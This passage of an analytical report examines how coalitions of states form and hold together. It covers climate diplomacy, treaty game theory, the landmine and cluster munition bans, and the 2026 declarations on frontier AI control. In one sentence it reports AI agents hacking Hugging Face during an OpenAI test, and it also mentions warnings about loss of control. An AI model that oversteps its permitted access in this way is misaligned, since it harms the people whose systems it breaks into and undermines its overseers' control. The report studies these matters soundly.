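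This was less of a change than it might seem, because Nigeria had told the Belém conference that countries should make the transition in their own way, and a meeting without negotiations suited that position well. The case for the transition had also grown stronger since Belém, as a war had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Several ministers at Santa Marta spoke about prices and energy security as much as about the climate.

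Participants committed to very little. Ministers talked in small closed groups, under a rule against attributing remarks to a speaker, and the hosts stressed that the talks weren't negotiations. The conference set up three working groups, on national roadmaps, on finance and subsidies, and on trade. Joining them was voluntary, and no country had to write a roadmap. Some Pacific and African states spoke in favour of a binding treaty on fossil fuels, which 18 states backed at the time, but the outcome didn't mention the treaty. The hosts nevertheless described the participants as "ready to advance their transition away from fossil fuels" (Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels (2026)).

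The closed format persuaded some participants that it was useful. Panama's envoy, Juan Carlos Monterrey Gómez, told Dunne that he had arrived wondering what he was doing there and that the discussions "completely flipped my perception". He had been calling for an end to fossil fuels long before he arrived, so the discussions changed his opinion of the meeting rather than his position on fossil fuels.

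Colombia, one of the group's two founders, had withdrawn by November. Its new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, had taken office in August with a promise to revive oil and gas exploration. AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reports that Ireland and Tuvalu were taking over and planned a second conference for July 2027. It quotes a policy adviser who counted 23 countries that had published national or regional roadmaps or said they would. One government's signature is a weak guide to what the next will do, even in Colombia, which had done the most to bring the other countries together.

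### Antalya, November 2026

As promised, Brazil presented its roadmap at the next climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey, on 10 November 2026. The Brazilian diplomat who had chaired the Belém talks told delegates that it was "not a mandate" and "not related to the negotiations", as Dunne (2026) reports in *Fossil-fuel roadmap presented at COP31*. The first draft of the main agreement called for faster action to phase out fossil fuels, but the second draft, on 19 November, didn't mention fossil fuels.

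The next morning, ministers and envoys from 23 countries appeared together to demand that the wording go back in. Carbon Brief's *23 countries call for COP31 cover text to include ‘transition away from fossil fuels’* (2026) names them. All but one had been on the list of supporters at Belém, and all but Fiji and Indonesia had been at Santa Marta. Indonesia may have changed its position, since it had been on the list of opponents a year earlier, but that list was too unreliable to tell.

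This time the supporters, including the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries, carried out their threat and rejected the final text, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, and was the first since 2009 to end without an overall agreement. Because decisions required consensus, supporters could refuse a deal that left out fossil fuels, just as opponents had kept the roadmap out in 2025.

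The refusal is better evidence of what these governments want than the letter at Belém was, because refusing meant giving up the commitments in the main text. Members still adopted separate decisions on several subjects. Months of contact after Belém may have helped by assuring each government that others would refuse too. But the governments may also have refused because the text had got worse from the EU's point of view, with a large role for capturing carbon dioxide that some saw as permission to go on burning fossil fuels. Another possible reason is that the supporters had already accepted a voluntary roadmap once, so it couldn't be offered as a consolation again.

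Sources disagree on how many countries refused. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a coalition of more than 130 countries facing a Saudi-led group of oil exporters and Russia. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give almost the opposite account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that is usually critical of rich countries. They blame the EU for the collapse and say the figure of 130 "fell flat" once it became clear that more than 100 countries in the African Group, the Arab Group, the Like-Minded Developing Countries and parts of other blocs did not support the demand.

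The two totals can't both be right, because the convention has fewer than 200 members. As with "80 for and 80 against", each side seems to have counted whole blocs as its own. European Parliament Research and *130 countries walked away from a COP pact* (2026), published by The Point, an Australian think tank's news site, together name 34 countries that refused, 27 of them EU members. Chatterjee and Kung rely on unnamed sources, but their description of how the blocs split is plausible. They report that on the last Saturday evening the EU went to see the chairs with a few members of AOSIS and of the least-developed countries, in the name of the High Ambition Coalition. A negotiator from another developing country then warned the chairs not to assume that those few spoke for the rest of their bloc.

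Campaigners for a fossil fuel treaty now hope to use the group that met in Santa Marta to start negotiations. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31* claims a bloc of more than 25 countries, up from the 18 that Dunne reported in April, and calls on them to seek a negotiating mandate through the conference in July 2027. Under Gustavo Petro, de la Espriella's predecessor, Colombia had been the most prominent coal and oil producer to support such a treaty.

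## Does a coalition of willing states change the states that stay out?

If the 25 or so countries that want a fossil fuel treaty wrote one, most of the world's coal, oil and gas would still come from countries outside it, so the members would achieve little of what they wanted on their own. Their success would depend on the holdouts, the states that stay out of a treaty but whose participation matters to its effect. A treaty can change how holdouts behave, perhaps by closing a market to them or by making a weapon disreputable. But it can also make staying out more attractive, because an outsider benefits from the members' efforts without contributing.

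### Three states out of a hundred

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many states will stay in a treaty when nobody can force them to. In an example with 100 states, each can cut a pollutant that harms them all equally. A state that cuts bears a cost of 2.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state will cut alone, since its cost would exceed its own benefit. The states that sign a treaty decide together whether to cut, and they cut only if it leaves them better off as a group.

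| States that act | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 99 |
| 100 | 97.5 | |

Three is the smallest number of states that gains by acting, and the coalition grows no larger. Each member stays because if it left, the other two would no longer gain by acting and would stop, so it would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth state would get 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 3 by staying out. Each of the 97 outsiders gets six times as much as a member, and all 100 states together get 292.5 out of a possible 9,750.

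All 100 states could sign and threaten to stop if any state left, but nobody would believe the threat. After one exit, the remaining 99 would get 96.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. A state could therefore leave, expecting the others to carry on, and get 99 instead of 97.5. The same threat works among three states because, if one left, the other two would be better off stopping.

In Barrett's model, larger coalitions are stable when acting costs more. At a cost of 60.5 the stable number is 61, and at 99.5 it is all 100, but full cooperation is then worth only 0.5 to each state. States in the model therefore cooperate most widely when they have the least to gain from it. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, caution that economists had based this view on examples with particular formulas. Real agreements also have more than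 three members, with environmental agreements averaging 25 countries according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Either governments have found ways to hold larger groups together, or many of these agreements require very little.

### How a coalition can grow

A minimum-participation clause can enlarge a coalition. If the treaty in the example takes effect only with 60 ratifications, the sixtieth state gets 57.5 if it ratifies and nothing if it doesn't. But if only 59 states ratified, those 59 could drop the clause, act anyway and get 56.5 each, and a state that expects this has no reason to be the sixtieth. Barrett also observes that most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires. The landmine treaty, for example, needed 40 ratifications and now has 162 members. This pattern suggests that the clause mainly helps states coordinate, by assuring the early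 ones that they won't be alone.

A coalition can also attract states by reserving some benefits for members. A state that joins gives up 2.5 and gets 1 back from its own cut, a net loss of 1.5. Money, technology or market access worth more than 1.5 to each state would bring in all 100, if only members could get it.

Members can also restrict trade with outsiders. Suppose each member's restrictions cause each outsider a loss of 0.05, and ignore the members' own losses. Three members can inflict a loss of only 0.15. With more than 30 members, the loss exceeds the 1.5 that a state loses by joining, so every remaining state does better by joining. Requiring 40 ratifications before the treaty takes effect solves the problem of reaching that number. States that ratify early lose nothing until then, the fortieth gains 37.5, and each later one loses 1.5 by joining but avoids a loss of at least 2.

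The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members, and nearly every country has joined. The restrictions deterred free riders and kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable deterrent. But Barrett also argues that protecting the ozone layer was unusually easy. A ban was so valuable relative to its cost that every industrialised country would have wanted one even if no other country acted, so the main task was to make joining attractive to poorer countries.

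None of the three weapons bans penalises outsiders either. Trade restrictions hurt a holdout only if it sells a lot to the members. This condition also matters for middle powers hoping to influence AI developers abroad.

### Wide treaties and deep ones

States mostly keep their treaty promises, although few treaties provide for punishment, and many scholars concluded that punishment is seldom necessary. But governments tend to choose treaties they can keep without much trouble, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They compare these scholars to a school board member who supports cutting an orchestra's rehearsals. She decides that rehearsals are useless because the orchestra plays about as many wrong notes as one in a district that made no cuts, but it may have switched to easier music.

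Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A threat to suspend the agreement for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it forever can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. SALT II, a 1979 Soviet-American agreement, limited long-range nuclear weapons but still allowed their number to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s made large cuts with no provision for punishment, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as deep because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons no longer exists.

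Their argument is about compliance, but it also applies to membership. A sponsor can often attract more states by asking for less, as the sponsors of the nuclear statements did when they dropped the word "outlaw". A text with 150 signatories may therefore require almost nothing of them.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes think that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They blame violations on vague wording, a lack of means and changes that governments can't control, and they recommend help and persuasion over sanctions. Downs and colleagues counter that Japan built a cruiser 20% bigger than it had announced during the naval treaty of the 1920s.

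Barrett argues that both sides neglect the harder problem of getting states to join a treaty. No norm obliges states to join treaties, although there is one of keeping those they have joined. He assumes that the members of his coalition of three always keep their word, but in this example the coalition would be the same size if they did so only under threat of punishment.

Governments may also have reasons to join a demanding treaty that Barrett's model leaves out. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, suppose that politicians want sustainable policies in future but find it tempting to raise consumption while in office. A treaty then lets them tie their successors' hands, and more countries sign, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. (The Santa Marta group had no treaty with which Colombia's government could have tied its successor's.)

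A shallow treaty can also become deeper. The Montreal Protocol at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals. Downs and colleagues describe this as little more than those countries were already prepared to do. Within five years, the members agreed to phase those chemicals out.

The depth of the landmine ban varies from member to member. A country with no mines and no hostile neighbours gave up nothing by joining, while others gave up a lot. According to the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor, cited in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Armies would have scrapped some of these anyway because they were old. But if Downs and colleagues are right about depth, and nobody punishes states for leaving, the first to leave should be those that gave up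 something they thought they might need.

### What holdouts have done with mines and cluster munitions

The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. Global Rift writes that even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years, and credits the treaty with making the weapon shameful. At least some of this restraint is older than the treaty. When the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, it ended a 32-year moratorium on exports, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025), so the moratorium began in 1992, five years before states signed the ban. Growing concern about mines may explain both the treaty and the restraint.

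A country gives up little by not laying mines when it isn't fighting a war where they would be useful, so the better test is what holdouts do when they are fighting. The United Nations, citing Landmine Monitor's findings, reported that Russia and Myanmar have used mines extensively. Human Rights Watch (2025) also lists use by Iran and North Korea. Landmine Monitor (2025) counts twelve countries outside the treaty that still develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines.

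Casualty counts are a poor measure of what holdout states are doing now. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and 1,891 of those casualties were in Myanmar (Associated Press, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). But in Syria, casualties rose by more than half largely because people were returning home after the war.

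Human Rights Watch (2026) knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member of the treaty since states adopted the ban in 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which belongs to the treaty, used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The treaty may not explain this difference, because governments that expected to need the weapon had good reason not to join. Poland and Romania declined to endorse the Oslo Declaration in 2007, and Human Rights Watch now includes both among nine countries with evidence of recent production.

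The United States doesn't seem to have resumed producing cluster munitions, but it hasn't given them up. The charity Handicap International (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make them for the United States. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

A state that stays out can also involve treaty members in what it does. Humanity & Inclusion, part of the same charity, describes a German television report that the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from a base in Germany, which is a party to the treaty. If the report is right, Germany may have assisted in something the treaty prohibits.

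### How the nuclear-armed states responded

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. On the day it was adopted in July 2017, Britain, France and the United States said they did not intend ever to join. A year later they rejected it again, this time with China and Russia. The five governments denied that the treaty could contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that develop from what states do and accept as binding. Such rules might otherwise apply to countries that hadn't signed.

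In March 2021, two months after the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stock of warheads. China has been expanding its arsenal too. Both were responding to rivals, and it is difficult to name a decision about nuclear weapons that either would have made differently without the ban. Still, the governments that rejected the treaty twice probably did not think it was irrelevant. They may have worried about public opinion in allied countries, where a ban could make it harder to host American weapons.

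Supporters of the nuclear ban can fairly say that it is young and that norms often take decades to spread. But its members had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so it can't have the direct effect that the other two treaties had, and nearly everything it might achieve depends on the states that stay out.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, becoming the first state to withdraw from a global humanitarian treaty, according to the ICRC. On 18 March, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they also wanted to leave the landmine ban, and Finland followed in April. These exits took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland, according to Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025). Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls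 this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five countries border Russia, and all five pointed to its invasion of Ukraine. This is roughly what the argument about depth predicts. Finland gave up a great deal when it joined the mine ban in 2012, fifteen years after the first signatures, and destroyed about a million mines to comply. It had also endorsed the Oslo Declaration on cluster munitions but never signed the treaty that followed. Estonia, Latvia and Poland stayed out of that treaty too, and the absence of these four states was a fair warning that they might not hold firmly to the mine ban. Lithuania was the only one of the five that had ever belonged to both treaties.

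The landmine treaty's rules gave them a reason to hurry. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war by then, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace.

Ukraine can no longer do so. It says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. There are signs that Ukraine has used mines since 2024, some apparently dropped by drones, though the scale is unclear.

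In the 100-state example, one exit ends the treaty. The landmine ban lost five of its 166 members but now has 162, so at least one more country has joined. The example evidently leaves out many of the reasons states belong to a treaty. Most members of the ban didn't give up mines in exchange for other countries doing the same. They wanted to protect civilians or their own reputations, or had no use for the weapon, and Finland's departure doesn't change those reasons. For the same reason, though, the members of a treaty that easily survives an exit have little to threaten a departing state with.

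### How much stigma is worth

Human Rights Watch (2025) counts the stigma against cluster munitions, along with the treaty itself, as the biggest accomplishment of the effort to ban them. It co-founded the campaign for the ban, so it has a reason to favor this view, and the claim should be tested. One approach is to assume that a government faces embarrassment whenever it uses, sells or reclaims a banned weapon, and goes ahead if the weapon seems worth the embarrassment.

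On this view, the withdrawals show that stigma was too weak to keep five governments that felt threatened by Russia in the treaty, but they don't show that it had no effect. The stigma may have been about as strong in 2025 as in 2012, while the value those governments put on mines rose sharply after 2022. Stigma should have even less effect on states that never joined, because nobody can accuse them of going back on a promise.

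The justifications governments give are some evidence that stigma still affects them. When the United States sent mines to Ukraine, officials stressed that the mines would become inert within weeks and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this kind of justification as evidence of a norm. Stigma may have influenced which mines the United States sent, but it didn't stop the delivery.

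Criticism by other members has had less visible effect. According to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* (2025), 47 countries formally condemned Lithuania's departure from the cluster munition treaty, yet Lithuania later left the landmine ban too, along with four other states. The condemnation carried no penalty, and it didn't come from Lithuania's most important defence ally, the United States, since that country had never joined either treaty.

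Stigma might weaken as more states leave, because each departure makes the next one less conspicuous. So far there is more sign of a slowdown in joining than of many states leaving. A paper for the Convention on Cluster Munitions' review conference acknowledges the slowdown (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). Vanuatu, which joined in September 2025, was the first new member since 2023.

Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties. It hosted the conference that finalised the landmine ban and started the process that led to the ban on cluster munitions. Finland joined the landmine ban late and never joined the cluster munitions ban. The comparison suggests that a coalition's early members may be the ones that stay when membership becomes more difficult, and that states persuaded to join later may leave. The evidence is limited, since it comes from only two countries and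 Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's.

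## What have states said so far about controlling frontier AI?

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, with signatures from 20 states and the European Commission. Støre was foreign minister when Norway started the process that led to the ban on cluster munitions. Governments had been issuing joint statements about AI for nearly three years before the call, and most of the states that signed it had signed at least one of those statements. The United States and China had also signed at least one, but they did not sign the call.

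### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, supported its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. According to Computer Weekly, the signatories saw substantial risks in both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. They promised to study these risks together and to meet again, but they did not agree to any restrictions.

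Fewer governments signed the next text. Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* reproduces the declaration that leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted in May 2024. The leaders welcomed cooperation between the public institutes that several of them had set up to test AI models. The UK government said these institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor safety incidents. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, but China signed neither text. The ministers' statement raised the idea of thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions.

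The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, paid less attention to safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that France had renamed the event from a safety summit to an "action" summit, and that action meant getting people to adopt AI. The final statement called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, supported it, according to the Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

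The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. It may also have wanted to stay close to a new American administration. A list of signatories doesn't show whether a government that declined to sign found the text too strict or too vague.

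In February 2026 the summit series moved to New Delhi, where more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration. It relied on voluntary initiatives and dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits. During the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether. Since the United States also endorsed the declaration, endorsing it is very weak evidence that a government would accept limits on AI.

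### How the September Call came about

Several events in the summer of 2026 made AI a more urgent subject. AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. Over 1,000 people who work on AI in the United States signed an appeal to slow down. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had also recently issued warnings.

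Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (16 September 2026) reports that warnings about AI had led Støre to start calling other governments. He argued that governments would have intervened if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He said he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response and expected to discuss it at the UN the following week.

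Five days later the Call came out with 22 names already on it. Støre and Stubb must have collected these privately, so the first 20 states did not find each other through the published text. This group resembles the Geneva lunch group that preceded the cluster munition ban. Publishing the Call could still help find states that nobody had contacted, and Støre and Stubb invited other countries to join.

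Støre's account also describes some persuasion, but by companies and events rather than other governments. A warning about a product is more believable when it comes from its sellers, who would normally want to play down the danger. Some commentators, however, think talk of doom benefits AI companies, for instance by making their products sound powerful. Either way, the 20 governments all heard the same warnings within a few weeks, which alone could explain why they said similar things at the same time.

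### What the Call asks for

The version that Finland's president published is less than a page long. It says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and makes one request to each of three groups.

The Call asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd here, because a test is hardly mandatory unless a government requires it, and the Call doesn't ask any government to pass such a law.

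The Call says governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, report serious safety incidents to each other, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This access matters to states without their own AI companies or testing institutes, which might otherwise have to rely on another country's judgement of how dangerous a model is. The Call also warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which presumably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

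The Call makes its most ambitious proposal in its most cautious language, asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) has a headline in which the leaders "seek" a UN-backed body, which goes further than the Call's wording. Governments that want a strong inspectorate can endorse exploring one, as can those that expect nothing to come of it. The Call doesn't specify what the thresholds would be or what states would do once they had met.

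The Call requires little of its signatories compared with earlier open declarations. It mentions no treaty or deadline, as the Oslo Declaration did, and no next meeting, as the Belém Declaration did. Most of the work would also fall on companies based in countries that didn't sign, much as the small islands' 1994 climate draft required cuts only from other countries. But some signatories would share the burden, since Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates have AI developers of their own.

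On the day of the launch, an interviewer asked Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a declaration changes (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). He admitted that it was a fair question, and answered that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research.

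### Who signed it and who didn't

Sources differ on the number of signatories. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. One more country may have joined overnight, but a reporter could also have counted Finland twice. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, gives 22 countries, probably because it counts names. Finland, Norway and the Netherlands each published a copy of the text, so there is more than one list to keep up to date.

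"Leaders" also slightly overstates the rank of some signatories. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, although the Emirati minister is also a deputy prime minister.

Only 8 of the EU's 27 members signed the Call for themselves: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Von der Leyen also signed, but her signature doesn't represent the whole EU. Counting all 27 members as supporters would almost double the number of states, from 20 to 39. Counting this way also inflated totals at the climate talks.

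Four of the five Nordic countries signed, as expected given who organised the Call. Sweden did not, perhaps because it had held a general election eight days earlier. No Latin American country is on the launch list. Of the seven states that led the push for a protocol on autonomous weapons, only Ireland signed. The others, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, are experienced at organising coalitions and might have been expected to sign early. They may care more about weapons than about companies' models, or Støre and Stubb may not have reached them in time.

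Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees from the Call. France, at least, was not absent because it opposed stronger controls. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* made the missing French signature its headline, but Emmanuel Macron urged stronger controls on AI at the UN the next day. Seven weeks later he launched his own text, which cites the Call with approval. He may have preferred to lead an initiative rather than join one. Norway had done much the same with cluster munitions in 2006.

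### A week in New York

The UN was already working on AI when the Call appeared. Its published timeline begins with a 2017 speech in which Secretary-General António Guterres praised AI's potential but warned of its effects on jobs and security. In 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which led to a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", and on the day of the Call it said that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

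Aguirre recounts that on Tuesday 22 September, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to the Assembly. Macron and Stubb asked for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

This continued existing policy. Kratsios had told the Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies, and he said much the same in Delhi. The American position held through a year when AI companies themselves began to ask for help and the country's best-known AI executives were among those warning of the dangers. This consistency is unusually clear evidence of a state's type. The unfriendly message was also the more revealing one, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Other governments could learn quite exactly from Trump's speech what to expect from Washington, but after Macron's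 they still had to wonder why France hadn't signed.

On Wednesday, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on AI. The Council heard from both the company whose test had gone wrong and the company its agents had hacked. All three speakers called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents, which are close to the first two requests in the Call. None of them needed to find out what the others thought, so their appeal was presumably meant for governments, especially the one that had rejected the idea the day before.

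Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but thought them inadequate. He wanted each country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and bar any that failed basic safety requirements from its market. The Call doesn't mention market bans, which a group of importing countries could impose without American consent.

### The Paris Call

French President Macron brought governments, companies and researchers together on 9 November. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued by his office, the Élysée, lists the Security Council meeting and the September Call among the efforts it builds on. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies also signed, as did four civil society organisations,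 including Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

The Paris text is several times as long as the September one and more concrete about testing. Signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and put testing tools and results in a repository anyone can use. They name loss of control as a risk, along with misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

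Developers commit to being able to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for company employees to report serious risks without fear of reprisals. An outsider could check both in a year's time.

Other passages are weaker than they sound. Signatories will comply strictly with safety standards that their national authorities have "established or recognized", which means little in a country whose authorities haven't established any. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. No body checks compliance, and there is no penalty for failing to comply. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

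The September Call proposed that UN members explore a new international institution. The Paris Call drops that idea and refers instead to an existing network of testing institutes. A government that supports testing but does not want new UN bodies could therefore sign in Paris without contradicting itself. The companies also had to be able to sign, which probably affected the wording.

Small differences between the published copies suggest that the text was still changing around the time of publication. In the French version, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". Canada's copy, which apparently went online about an hour earlier, lacks the last two words. If somebody added them that evening, at least one signatory cared enough about verification to ask for them.

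### Why so few states signed in Paris

The Paris Call started with six states and the September Call with twenty. Part of the gap closed at once. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, lists nine states, the new ones being Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. (It has nine companies rather than ten. Sakana AI of Tokyo is missing, and so are the civil society groups, so this may be a clerical matter rather than a withdrawal.)

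Invitations may explain some of the rest. The September text was a short appeal that a leader could approve over the phone, released as heads of government were arriving in New York. The Paris text describes itself as the result of "today's discussions", so a state that wasn't at the meeting had less opportunity to sign. Neither the Canadian nor the Dutch copy identifies who was invited. Distance was not the obstacle, since *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Stubb joined by video.

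The list of companies offers a clue. Several of them come from countries with few frontier developers, and it would be strange for France to invite a country's company but not its government:

| Company that signed | Home country | Did the government sign by 10 November? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Yes, after the first list |
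| Sakana AI (first list only) | Japan | Yes, after the first list |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | No |
| Domyn | Italy | No |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | United States | No |

Germany had signed the September Call, so it is unlikely to object to testing AI models. It could have objected to a particular clause, such as the one on legal responsibility for large-scale damage, or its ministries could have needed more than a day to agree. Longer and more specific texts need approval from more officials, so a short list of signatories soon after a launch can reflect slow approval as well as weak support.

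The most interesting signatories are three of the leading American developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have made commitments to a group of foreign governments even though the US government wants no international governance of AI. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had nothing equivalent. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company, so the text doesn't cover a good part of frontier AI development.

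### China's organisation, the G20 and Britain

China has gone further than a declaration. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 states signed up in July 2026, more than the September Call had at its launch. Joining an organisation also normally involves more than endorsing a text, for example sending delegates and paying dues.

The two numbers measure different things, though. When China proposed the organisation, it stressed sharing technology and helping developing countries build their own capacity. A poor country has good reasons to join such a body even if it has no opinion about frontier models. The 29 signatures show that China can gather partners on AI, but not that those partners want to control the most capable systems. Belonging to China's organisation is also compatible with supporting the Norwegian and Finnish text.

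The G20, which brings together most of the world's largest economies, is another possible forum. The United States holds the group's presidency in 2026 and has asked it not to create a body to oversee AI. Since the G20 works by consensus, a member that makes such a request is in effect announcing that it would veto one.

Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. In the week of the September Call, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during that year, Stanciuc reported. The plan is called the "Manchester Compact", after the city region where Burnham was once mayor. It gives Britain a possible motive, much like France's, for not signing the September Call. A country that hopes to bring Washington and Beijing to an agreement may not want to have signed a text that neither of them supports.

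That explanation fits what Britain did next. It signed the Paris Call, which proposes no new institution. On 12 November its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Norway's Micaelsen signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). In it, the two countries promise closer work between their testing bodies and say they will look for ways "UK and Norwegian initiatives" can reinforce cooperation in international forums. They don't name the initiatives, but the Manchester Compact and the September Call are the obvious candidates.

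The two organisers seem to have noticed each other's plans and to want to avoid competing. Public statements may have helped, but Britain and Norway are NATO allies that had already agreed a strategic partnership in 2024, so their officials would have known whom to contact anyway. Most of the statement covers other subjects, including data centres, computer chips and defence, and it creates no legal obligations.

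### Which states appear on which lists

The table covers the 24 states that signed at least one of the two texts of autumn 2026, followed by five others that matter to any agreement. The 2025 column uses the AI Action Summit's published list, the September column uses the launch list, and the November column uses the Dutch list.

| State | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Paris statement 2025 | September Call 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
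|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Bahrain | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Estonia | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Finland | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
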